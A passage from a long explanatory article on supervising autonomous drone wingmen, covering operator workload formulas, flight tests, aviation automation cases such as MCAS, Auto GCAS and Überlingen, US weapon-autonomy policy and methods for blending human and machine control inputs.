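If a wingman can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. Each wingman's cycle lasts 75 seconds, which is exactly enough time for five 15-second interactions.

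In practice, two vehicles may need help at once, so one has to wait, or the operator may not notice that a vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) therefore added waiting time to the interaction time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. If each interaction in the example comes after a 15-second wait, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

Adding the wait there involves a judgement about what counts as effective control. If the operator's busy time were all that mattered, waiting would increase the number of vehicles one person could direct. Each cycle would last 90 seconds, enough for six interactions, but every wingman would spend a sixth of its time waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell count that time as a loss and present their result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

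To find out how long vehicles wait, they had 12 people, nine of them with some piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Three people worked with each of four displays:

- a table of times and targets;
- a timeline with the same information;
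- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them;
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem, and 35 seconds waiting in queues. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, so even operators who had little to do by hand missed problems. Operators whose display suggested ways to relieve busy periods became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing.

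The experiment is weak evidence about which display is best, because only three people used each one. The gap between unnoticed problems and queues is more convincing, because it is large and comes from all 12 people. It suggests that making a wingman's need for help obvious could raise fan-out more than shortening the exchange that follows.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes identical vehicles with separate tasks. Wingmen may carry different equipment and work together, so an order to one can change what the others should do. The formula also uses averages, but combat produces surges in demand for the pilot's attention. If an ambush makes all five wingmen in the example need attention at the same moment, the last one waits 60 seconds and flies 15 kilometres in that time at 250 metres per second.

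Interaction time also varies, even for the same vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich divide the operator's effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the instruction. Intent-based command makes the instruction easier to express and takes over part of the planning. It helps much less with understanding the situation, which Olsen and Goodrich think is probably the greatest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. The effort grows with the number of robots because the operator has more to remember and choose between.

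Neglect time can also be misleading. Making a robot slower lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help, but it also gets less done. Operators who don't trust a robot interrupt it before it needs help, which shortens its neglect time in practice.

For a fighter pilot, the formula's largest omission is the work of flying and fighting in their own aircraft. A fan-out of five leaves the operator no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, and that limit alone would reduce five wingmen to three and a half. If flying and fighting left a pilot 40% of their attention for wingmen, the formula would allow two, or about one once the 15-second waits are included.

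### Wingmen in flight tests

Proposals call for more wingmen per pilot than that. Penney referred to industry studies with six or seven uncrewed aircraft for each piloted one. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported earlier suggestions of three to eight, and wrote that it was still unclear how many the US Air Force expected one person to manage.

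The flight tests began with one drone at a time. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older drone that stands in for the new wingmen, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine lists another flight with the same pairing in February 2026. In the test the magazine reported in May, the F-35 stayed on the ground, and the pilot's orders included tactical manoeuvres and changes to the drone's coordinates. The test shows that the commands worked over a satellite link, but it reveals little about workload because the pilot wasn't also flying an aircraft.

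Crewed fighters flew beside the new wingmen in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. An F-22 pilot first controlled one in early October, giving high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, Anduril's prototype. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reported that the wingman's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This test was the closest yet to the intended use, because the pilot was airborne and the wingman was a prototype of the real product. However, it involved only one wingman, and the account comes from the Air Force, which runs the programme.

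Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, described the interface in the first Nevada flight as "simple and intuitive". A successful demonstration shows that a pilot can send an order and a drone can carry it out, but establishing that the interface is simple would require measuring how long pilots spend on the tablet and how well they fly while using it.

Pilots at first asked for as much information as possible and detailed control over the wingmen, according to Cantwell's account of a 2026 panel of Air Force officers. As they gained confidence through repeated practice, much of it in simulators, they asked for less data, which reduced their mental workload.

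That change could mean that pilots had learned which details they didn't need, or that they had stopped checking things they should have checked. Cantwell gives no figures that would show which is true, and a pilot might feel equally comfortable in either case. The difference would show when a wingman failed without warning, as an automated pilot did in a simulator study at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

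### An automated pilot that avoided rings

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues gave 28 non-pilots a task much like the search order above. Each participant sat in a simulated aircraft cabin as an analyst and identified ships off a coast while an automated pilot flew. Armed enemy ships had rings around them showing the range of their weapons, and the aircraft took damage inside a ring.

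The automated pilot had two behaviours. In Waypoint, it flew a set search pattern, and the analyst had to enter new waypoints to keep it out of the rings. In Collision Avoidance, it steered around the rings by itself, and the analyst could still redirect it.

Collision Avoidance used a route planner and a control barrier function, which limits how fast an aircraft may approach a boundary. If *h* is the distance to the edge of a ring, *h* may shrink no faster than α × *h*, where α is a constant. With α at 0.05 per second, an aircraft 4 kilometres from the edge may close at 200 metres per second, and one 2 kilometres away at 100. To stay within the limit at 2 kilometres while still flying at 200 metres per second, an aircraft would have to head 60 degrees away from the direct line to the edge. At the edge the permitted closing speed is zero, so the aircraft can fly along the ring but not across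 it. The computer repeatedly looks for the control input that is closest to the planned one while obeying the limit for every ring.

With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage under either behaviour. With more and faster ships, damage rose under Waypoint but stayed low in most Collision Avoidance runs, although those missions took longer. Results were also more consistent under Collision Avoidance, where the middle half of participants spanned 0.057 on a combined damage and time score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.163 under Waypoint.

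However, the analysts seemed to know less about what was around them when they used Collision Avoidance. In the busy scenario, 70.3% passed a question about the situation after flying with Waypoint, but only 44.4% did after flying with Collision Avoidance. There was no difference in the easier scenario. Part of the gap may exist because the questions differed in difficulty. For example, one question in the busy Waypoint scenario asked how many red targets had appeared and accepted an answer that was off by one, while the corresponding Collision Avoidance question asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships.

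When moving rings overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, sometimes no control input obeyed the rule for all of them. The automated pilot then flew into a ring without warning, and analysts who failed to redirect it took damage. Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the control station as much under Collision Avoidance as under Waypoint, so looking at the screen did not ensure they noticed the problem in time.

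The automated pilot could carry out its order but could not report that the order had become impossible. It would be easy to add a warning when the computer's search for a safe input fails, but by then the aircraft may be seconds from the ring. To give the analyst time to understand the situation and choose another route, the machine would have to predict that its options were running out.

### A second job in a single-seat cockpit

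Many of the Georgia Tech participants said that Collision Avoidance let them delegate navigation and concentrate on identifying ships. This supports the claim that delegation frees attention, but the participants weren't also flying an aircraft. The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first crewed partner for its wingmen, and because the F-22 has only one seat, its pilot would have to fly while directing them.

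Delegating to a wingman takes far less of the pilot's attention than steering it by hand, but it adds work compared with flying alone, because the pilot must give orders, read reports and answer questions. Penney warned that pilots will not find wingmen useful if managing them takes so much attention from their main duties that it endangers the mission. He counted communication and coordination as part of that burden.

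Four years later, the Air Force had not solved the problem. Trevithick reported that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. Cropsey wanted something like a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. Manufacturers are working on the displays, including a BAE Systems helmet display meant to turn a fighter pilot into a one-person command centre, described in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026). A better display can help a pilot find information faster, but the pilot still has to make the decisions.

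Lengthening the time a wingman can operate without attention, called its neglect time, could help more than speeding up the interface. A wingman that needs 15 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone takes up 20% of the pilot's time. Halving the interaction reduces that to 11%, while extending the time alone to five minutes reduces it to about 5%. But a pilot who has ignored a wingman for five minutes has more to catch up on. If the exchange then takes 45 seconds, the share rises to 13%, and the pilot may have to spend all 45 seconds on it while evading a missile.

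## Authority, responsibility and the power to overrule

A pilot who is busy evading a missile may leave an autonomous wingman unsupervised for several minutes and still have to answer for what it does. In a cockpit, control, authority and responsibility usually belong to the same person, but here the wingman has control while the pilot keeps responsibility. Control is steering the vehicle. Authority is the power to decide what it does, including the power to overrule the other party. Responsibility means being answerable, in law or by rule, for the outcome.

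Control, authority and responsibility can each exist without the other two. A student pilot on a first lesson has control, but the instructor can take over at any moment and is responsible for the flight. A passenger who presses the button to end a driverless taxi ride has a little authority, since the car pulls over, but isn't steering and wouldn't be responsible for a collision. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car generally has to compensate people it injures, even if a friend was driving and chose the route, so the keeper can have responsibility without control or authority.

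### Pritchett's argument

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued in a 2026 talk that aviation has split authority from responsibility in a way that sets pilots up to fail. As Aerospace America (2026) reported it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight, even if that pilot is remote and however much automation is in use.
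2. The pilot can delegate authority to a machine and can revoke it.
3. The pilot cannot delegate responsibility.
4. Present designs let the machine act as it likes while the pilot watches for subtle faults, often with incomplete information, and must take over at once when one appears.
5. People are bad at this kind of watching.
6. So pilots have to answer for actions that they cannot properly oversee.

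The regulation pairs responsibility with authority by making the pilot both "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. It does not make the pilot the only one answerable. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing paid compensation to victims' families, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge.

Revoking authority is harder than delegating it, because the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, have time to act, and have another way to fly the aircraft. Neogi and colleagues consider an electric aircraft with eight rotors whose flight control system suffers a catastrophic fault, and find it unclear what a pilot could do, if anything. The second premise therefore assumes more than present designs allow. Correcting it strengthens Pritchett's conclusion, because the pilot is still responsible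 for authority that nobody can revoke.

The third premise holds for an individual pilot, who cannot give up responsibility by switching on automation, but legislatures can reassign that responsibility. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the person in the driver's seat will not be criminally liable for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The company behind the feature will answer to the regulator instead. An aviation law could similarly shift responsibility to the makers or operators of autonomous co-pilots.

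Such a law would remove the unfairness to the pilot and give manufacturers a reason to build machines that need human intervention less often. But it wouldn't help much when something fails, because the person on board might still be the only one able to step in and would have less reason to be ready.

Neogi and colleagues define an authority–responsibility mismatch as a case in which one agent may perform an activity but another is responsible for its outcome. Airline captains have worked with this mismatch for decades, because they are responsible for landings that their co-pilots fly. The arrangement works because a co-pilot explains what they are about to do, asks for help, and has a licence to lose. A machine has no licence, but it could explain its actions and ask for help. Brinkmann reports that Pritchett wants an "autonomous subordinate" that knows its limits and when to call for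 help, so that nobody has to supervise it constantly. The mismatch seems tolerable if the machine can do this, but hard to defend otherwise.

Pritchett's group has simulated what happens when the responsible party has to check instead. Neogi and colleagues describe the simulation, in which five small electric aircraft made 60 flights in a day to deliver cookies. One aircraft had a failing battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a trip. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and checking added to the workload. When the workload rose, checks were delayed until they were too late to help.

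The agents were software models, so boredom and inattention did not cause the misses. This supports Pritchett's argument because it suggests that a more alert supervisor would still miss some faults.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Outside this range, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) may become so steep that the wings stall and lose lift, or the wings may bend further than they can withstand. In airliners with computerised controls, flight-envelope protection limits or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside its envelope.

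Airbus has used hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, pulling the stick fully back produces at most 2.5 g, or two and a half times the normal load, and pushing it fully sideways produces at most 67 degrees of bank. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which make the controls heavier near the edge of the flight envelope but let a pilot who pulls hard enough go past it.

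Soft limits help when only a manoeuvre beyond the normal limit will save the aircraft. Airliner structures must carry 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g without breaking, so they have some strength in reserve above 2.5 g. An airliner pulling out of a dive follows an arc of radius V²/(g(n − 1)), where V is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and n the load in g. At 150 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, it loses about 205 metres of height if a hard limit holds it to 2.5 g, and about 123 metres if the pilot can pull 3.5 g. The difference is about 80 metres, but it falls to about 9 metres in a 10-degree descent.

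In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet above the Pacific before its crew recovered at a load of about 5 g. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed with everyone alive. A hard limit on load, which the pilots could not have overridden, might have killed them by preventing that recovery, although a hard limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

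Hard limits in the flight-control software let a pilot immediately command the maximum allowed maneuver, without having to find the limit by feel. After an A320 lost both engines to bird strikes and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB found that the captain had been able to hold the stick fully back without risking a stall. The same software weakened his nose-up commands in the last seconds, which may have made the impact harder.

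A computer that can overrule the pilot depends on having the right data. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 over Western Australia sent brief false spikes in the angle of attack to the flight control computers, and the computers twice pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back, at first with no apparent effect. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were hurt. The aircraft had three sources for the angle of attack, but the software that compared them mishandled spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

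### MCAS

Boeing's preference for letting pilots overrule automation did not prevent a worse failure on its 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle seemed too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

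A change during development let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one go, instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could trim the nose back up with switches under their thumbs, but if the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS, an automated flight control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then gave control to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

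The pilots could in principle overrule MCAS, because two switches cut off the electric trim. A Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped unwanted nose-down trim on older 737s, did not stop MCAS. The false reading also set off several warnings at once.

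The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. They did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation within about four seconds. A US congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can correct with the control column alone.

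### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots have come to accept a system that takes control of the aircraft from them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the fighter is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

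Its designers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

Auto GCAS acts very late to avoid interfering with the pilot. Take an upright fighter in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. It loses 125 metres of height every second, and a 5 g pull-up uses about 210 metres. A system that waits for the last possible moment therefore acts less than two seconds before the fighter would otherwise hit the ground, plus whatever margin its designers add. This timing removes most disagreements between pilot and machine, because a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so, and one who hasn't is usually unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere.

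In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived faster than sound. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed orders to recover, but the student could not hear them. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts exceed ten. Nobody can prove that every one of them would have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The system's authority is temporary, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery.

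### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying toward each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the radar system's collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

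Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft from their transponder signals and works out escape manoeuvres. The two units coordinate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend, but TCAS does not move the controls itself.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the order to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders. All 71 people on board died, including 52 children.

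The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. The controller intended the Boeing to stay level while the Tupolev passed below it, whereas the TCAS instructions would have taken the Tupolev above the Boeing. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. German investigators found that the international rules on which had priority were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev operator's documents gave crews reason to put the controller first.

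Aviation rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller stops directing them until they report that the conflict is over. TCAS takes priority because it has more recent altitude data and can coordinate with the system in the other aircraft. It can still be wrong about traffic whose transponder is off or faulty. But a rule that everyone knows in advance is very useful here, because a crew has no time to find out what the other crew has decided.

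### Autoland in December 2025

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, informs controllers by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself, and a pilot can switch it off. Its first reported emergency use was on 20 December 2025, when a King Air flying from Aspen had trouble with its cabin pressure and Autoland landed it near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that two pilots were on board and that neither was incapacitated.

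So either a person or the system itself had started an automatic landing in an aircraft that two people could have flown. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) includes the Federal Aviation Administration's statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the system "was activated", which leaves open who activated it. Garmin's first statement, which AIN printed, confirmed the activation and the successful landing but did not identify who or what had activated the system.

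According to Flying, the chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that Autoland started by itself after the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the cabin air is, passed a safe level. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that, according to the operator, the pilots then deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". The headline is a little misleading, because the crew decided to let Autoland continue, not to start it. The company is describing its own crew, and its account goes further than the official statements, but it is consistent with them.

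On that account, Autoland had control for the landing, the pilots kept the authority to take it back, and the pilot in command was responsible throughout. The error was in Autoland's automated radio broadcasts, which falsely reported an incapacitated pilot. The false report did no harm that day, but controllers who believe that nobody on board can fly may stop offering help that the crew could use.

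### When a machine should win

These cases point to four conditions for letting a machine overrule a person: the person has too little time to act, the machine is seldom wrong, people can see what it is doing, and they can undo it. A rough calculation shows how the conditions trade off. Let *s* be how often pilots would crash without the override, and *e* the share of those crashes that it prevents. Let *f* be how often it acts when it shouldn't, and *k* the chance that a false action ends in a crash. The override reduces crashes if

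s × e > f × k

Suppose that, without the override, one flight in ten million would end in the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. Suppose also that the override would prevent 90% of these crashes but would activate by mistake ten times in every ten million flights. It would then save more aircraft than it destroys only if fewer than 9% of the mistaken activations caused a crash.

Speed affects the left side, because when pilots have time to save themselves, the machine has little to add and *s* is small. Reliability reduces *f*, while visibility and reversibility reduce *k*. A fault in one condition can therefore outweigh strength in another. False data set off MCAS repeatedly on three known flights, and two of them crashed, which makes *k* two-thirds. At that rate, MCAS would have had to prevent at least two crashes for every three such flights, but it was designed to smooth the handling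 in a situation that few crews would ever meet.

Auto GCAS does much better on the same test. Its pilots often have no time to react, and a false activation usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climb, which they can stop. That climb could be deadly close to another aircraft, which is one reason to rank "do no harm" first.

One practical weakness of the calculation is that designers must estimate *f* and *k* before the system enters service. Boeing based its estimate of *k* on how quickly it thought pilots would react. A fair test would use ordinary crews who aren't expecting the false action, with all the other warnings going off. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, though some people would reasonably mind more about a crash that the machine caused than about one it failed to prevent.

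### Human approval of weapon release

A missile usually cannot be recalled after launch, so an armed wingman fails the reversibility condition once it fires. The common remedy is to require a person to approve the launch first. US policy is less strict about this approval than some officers suggest.

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described that update as still pending in July, so the 2023 text governed that month's live-fire test. The new version was due by early September and may have changed the requirements since.

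The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

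Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Whether or not it is reviewed, a weapon must stay within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

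None of this requires a person to approve each shot. According to a separate report in Aerospace America (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on the wingman programme, told the forum at which Pritchett spoke that the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive, had already rejected that reading in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He points out that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive and that the omission was intentional. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon supports his reading. Borger's remark is better evidence of how the Air Force currently runs its wingmen than of what the directive requires.

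Tests have followed the stricter practice. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 drones against simulated opponents. Aerospace America reports that the test team requires its software agents to request permission before every simulated shot. A YFQ-44A wingman fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert on 10 July 2026 (the date in the caption to the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase*, 2026). The target was digital, so the test could show that the aircraft and missile worked together, but not whether a pilot under pressure would approve the right target.

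The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", but it does not describe those parameters. The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks a particular aircraft and the machine handles the steps that follow. They are harder to reconcile if the parameters allow an attack on any bomber in an area for the next ten minutes, because the machine would then be choosing the target. Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a group an operator has selected.

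Approval also requires a working radio link. The announcement says the operator keeps command and control "at all times", but no radio can guarantee that. If a wingman needs permission to fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Horowitz expects this kind of jamming in a war in the western Pacific, and imagines a later wingman with orders to attack enemy bombers on its own. The commander who sent it would supply the human judgment beforehand and be responsible for the result, but would have no way to overrule the wingman if it mistook an airliner for a bomber.

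Horowitz's example is Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The case for speed is strong there, and Horowitz describes decades of safe use. But there have been accidents. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US Navy aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the two crew ejected and survived. An operator had used their own judgment in enabling the gun, but did so too early, while the aircraft was still in range.

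Congress may tighten the rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, describes draft language that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. It would require operators to be able to supervise such systems, intervene or end an action, and fall back on manual control. A wingman with a good link could meet those terms, but under jamming it could do so only by holding its fire until the link came back.

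## Blending human and machine control inputs

In shared control, a human and a machine act on the same control at the same time. This allows compromise, because the machine can add a few degrees to a turn or take a few away, while approving or vetoing its action is all-or-nothing.

Shared control takes three forms. Blending mixes the two inputs into one command. Switching gives the whole command to one party at a time. Limiting changes the human's input only when it is unsafe, and then as little as possible, as flight-envelope protection does. Switching is a borderline case of shared control, which *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats as blending in which one party's share is 100%. Wu, Zhao and Yu report in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) that blending has become the dominant form, partly because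 frequent switching can irritate people and worsen the system's performance.

### The blending rule

The usual rule is a weighted average:

u = α·u_human + (1 − α)·u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle, such as a steering angle, and α is the human's share, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.75 and the driver steers 10° left while the machine steers 4° left, the car steers 8.5° left.

The hard part is choosing α. Some designers fix it. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) set α to 0.5 by rule of thumb to mix an operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program. Other designers vary α with the machine's confidence, the risk of a collision or the operator's state. A car might reduce α as the time to a collision shortens, or when the driver looks away from the road.

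Confidence has the clearest mathematical basis. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, derived the blending rule from probability theory for the case in which human and machine each have a single preferred command. The human's share is then

α = σ/(σ + γ)

where σ is the variance of the machine's plan, a measure of its uncertainty, and γ sets how far the result may depart from the human's input. With σ = 4 and γ = 12, α is 0.25. If fog raises σ to 36, α rises to 0.75 and the human gets most of the control.

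Trautman also warns against counting the operator's input twice. Some systems guess the operator's goal from the joystick, plan a path to that goal, and then average the path with the same joystick input. A mistaken push on the stick therefore affects the result twice, and it is unclear how to adjust the averaging weights to correct for this.

### Two safe commands that add up to a crash

Imagine a small drone 100 metres from a tower 20 metres wide, which lies dead ahead. The pilot steers 10° left and the machine steers 10° right. Either command clears the tower, but most mixtures of them do not:

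| Human's share, α | Resulting course | Distance from the tower's centre line (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° left | 17.6 | Clears |
| 0.8 | 6° left | 10.5 | Barely clears |
| 0.7 | 4° left | 7.0 | Hits |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | 0 | Hits the middle |
| 0.2 | 6° right | 10.5 | Barely clears |
| 0 | 10° right | 17.6 | Clears |

Any value of α between about 0.21 and 0.79 causes a crash. Varying α with risk doesn't solve the problem and could make it worse, because if the machine's share grows smoothly as the tower gets closer, the command has to pass through straight ahead as it swings from left to right.

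Giving nearly all the weight to one side avoids the tower, but it either lets the machine override a pilot who had already chosen a safe path or leaves the pilot without help. Trautman proved that this weakness is general: when either party has more than one good option, a weighted average is generally not the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. This result rests on mathematics alone.

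### Choosing between whole plans

Trautman's remedy is for the machine to keep several complete plans and score each on its own merits and its closeness to what the operator is doing. Suppose the machine rates passing 10° to the right of the tower at 0.6 and passing 8° to the left at 0.4, while the pilot is steering 10° left. The plans differ from the pilot's course by 20° and 2°. If agreement falls off as exp(−d²/100), where d is the difference in degrees, the right-hand plan scores 0.6 × 0.018 = 0.011 and the left-hand plan scores 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.38. The machine helps the pilot go left, although it would have gone right by itself. Averaging 8° and 10° left is harmless because both courses pass on the same side of the tower.

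This works only if the machine's candidate plans include the pilot's. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images as well as text, to try to infer a driver's plan. When the driver intervenes, the model receives three camera images taken half a second apart, a description of the driver's steering, pedals and attention, and the automation's plan. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then picks the driver's plan, picks the automation's, or proposes one that combines their aims.

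In one scenario, a parked car's door opens into the lane while traffic approaches from the other direction. Averaging an input to stop behind the door with one to swing out around it could send the car slowly into the door. SAFe-Copilot works with the aims behind the inputs instead, and can treat crossing the solid centre line as a temporary manoeuvre to get past the door.

The team built 40 such scenarios in a driving simulator and scripted the human plans, some good and some bad. SAFe-Copilot accepted every good human plan. Its decisions were all correct when the scripted human was right three-quarters of the time, and 90% were correct when the human was right only a quarter of the time. In the latter case, one in five of the human plans it accepted was bad. A fixed decision tree got about 60% right, partly because it banned crossing solid lines even when that was the safe choice.

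Real people took part only as judges, in an online survey. The 38 respondents saw the same images and descriptions as the model and agreed with its choice 92% of the time, but they had unlimited time and no car to control. In a larger test of 180 simulated scenarios, adding SAFe-Copilot and human input to an automated driver cut the collision rate from 46.1% to 38.9%. Nguyen and colleagues do not identify who supplied that human input. They also compared the result only with automation alone, so the human's advice could account for the improvement, regardless of how it was combined with the machine's plan. They give no response time for the model, which matters because a car at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres for every second the model takes.

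### Limiting the human, and limiting the machine

A limiter handles the tower more simply. The pilot's 10° left is safe, so the limiter leaves it unchanged. If the pilot steers only 3° left, which would hit the tower, the limiter makes the smallest correction that clears it, increasing the angle to just under 6°.

One way to build such a limiter is with a control barrier function, the method that kept the Georgia Tech aircraft out of most weapon rings. It has trouble when the pilot steers straight at a ring, because the ways around it to the left and right are then equally close. A slight stick movement could switch the limiter's output between left and right, so the limiter has to keep to one side.

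In the methods described so far, the machine corrects the human. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) instead uses barriers to restrain the machine. It also identifies a structural weakness in arbitration, the process that sets how much influence the pilot and the machine each have. Many arbitration schemes adjust the machine's help according to the pilot's workload, but they measure that workload while the machine is already helping. Suppose a fault adds a slowly growing input to the elevator, which controls pitch. The aircraft departs from its path, and the pilot works to bring it back. If the scheme calculates the acceptable range of workload from the aircraft's actual motion, the range shifts along with the fault, and the scheme keeps letting the faulty input through. An earlier method by Uzun and Yildiz failed in this way.

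They address this by calculating the limits from a simulation of the same aircraft flown by a model pilot without assistance, so the machine cannot affect them. This baseline sets the acceptable range of workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. Another barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the baseline. At each moment, the computer chooses the assistance closest to what the automation requested that stays within all the limits. A solution always exists because zero assistance always meets the limits.

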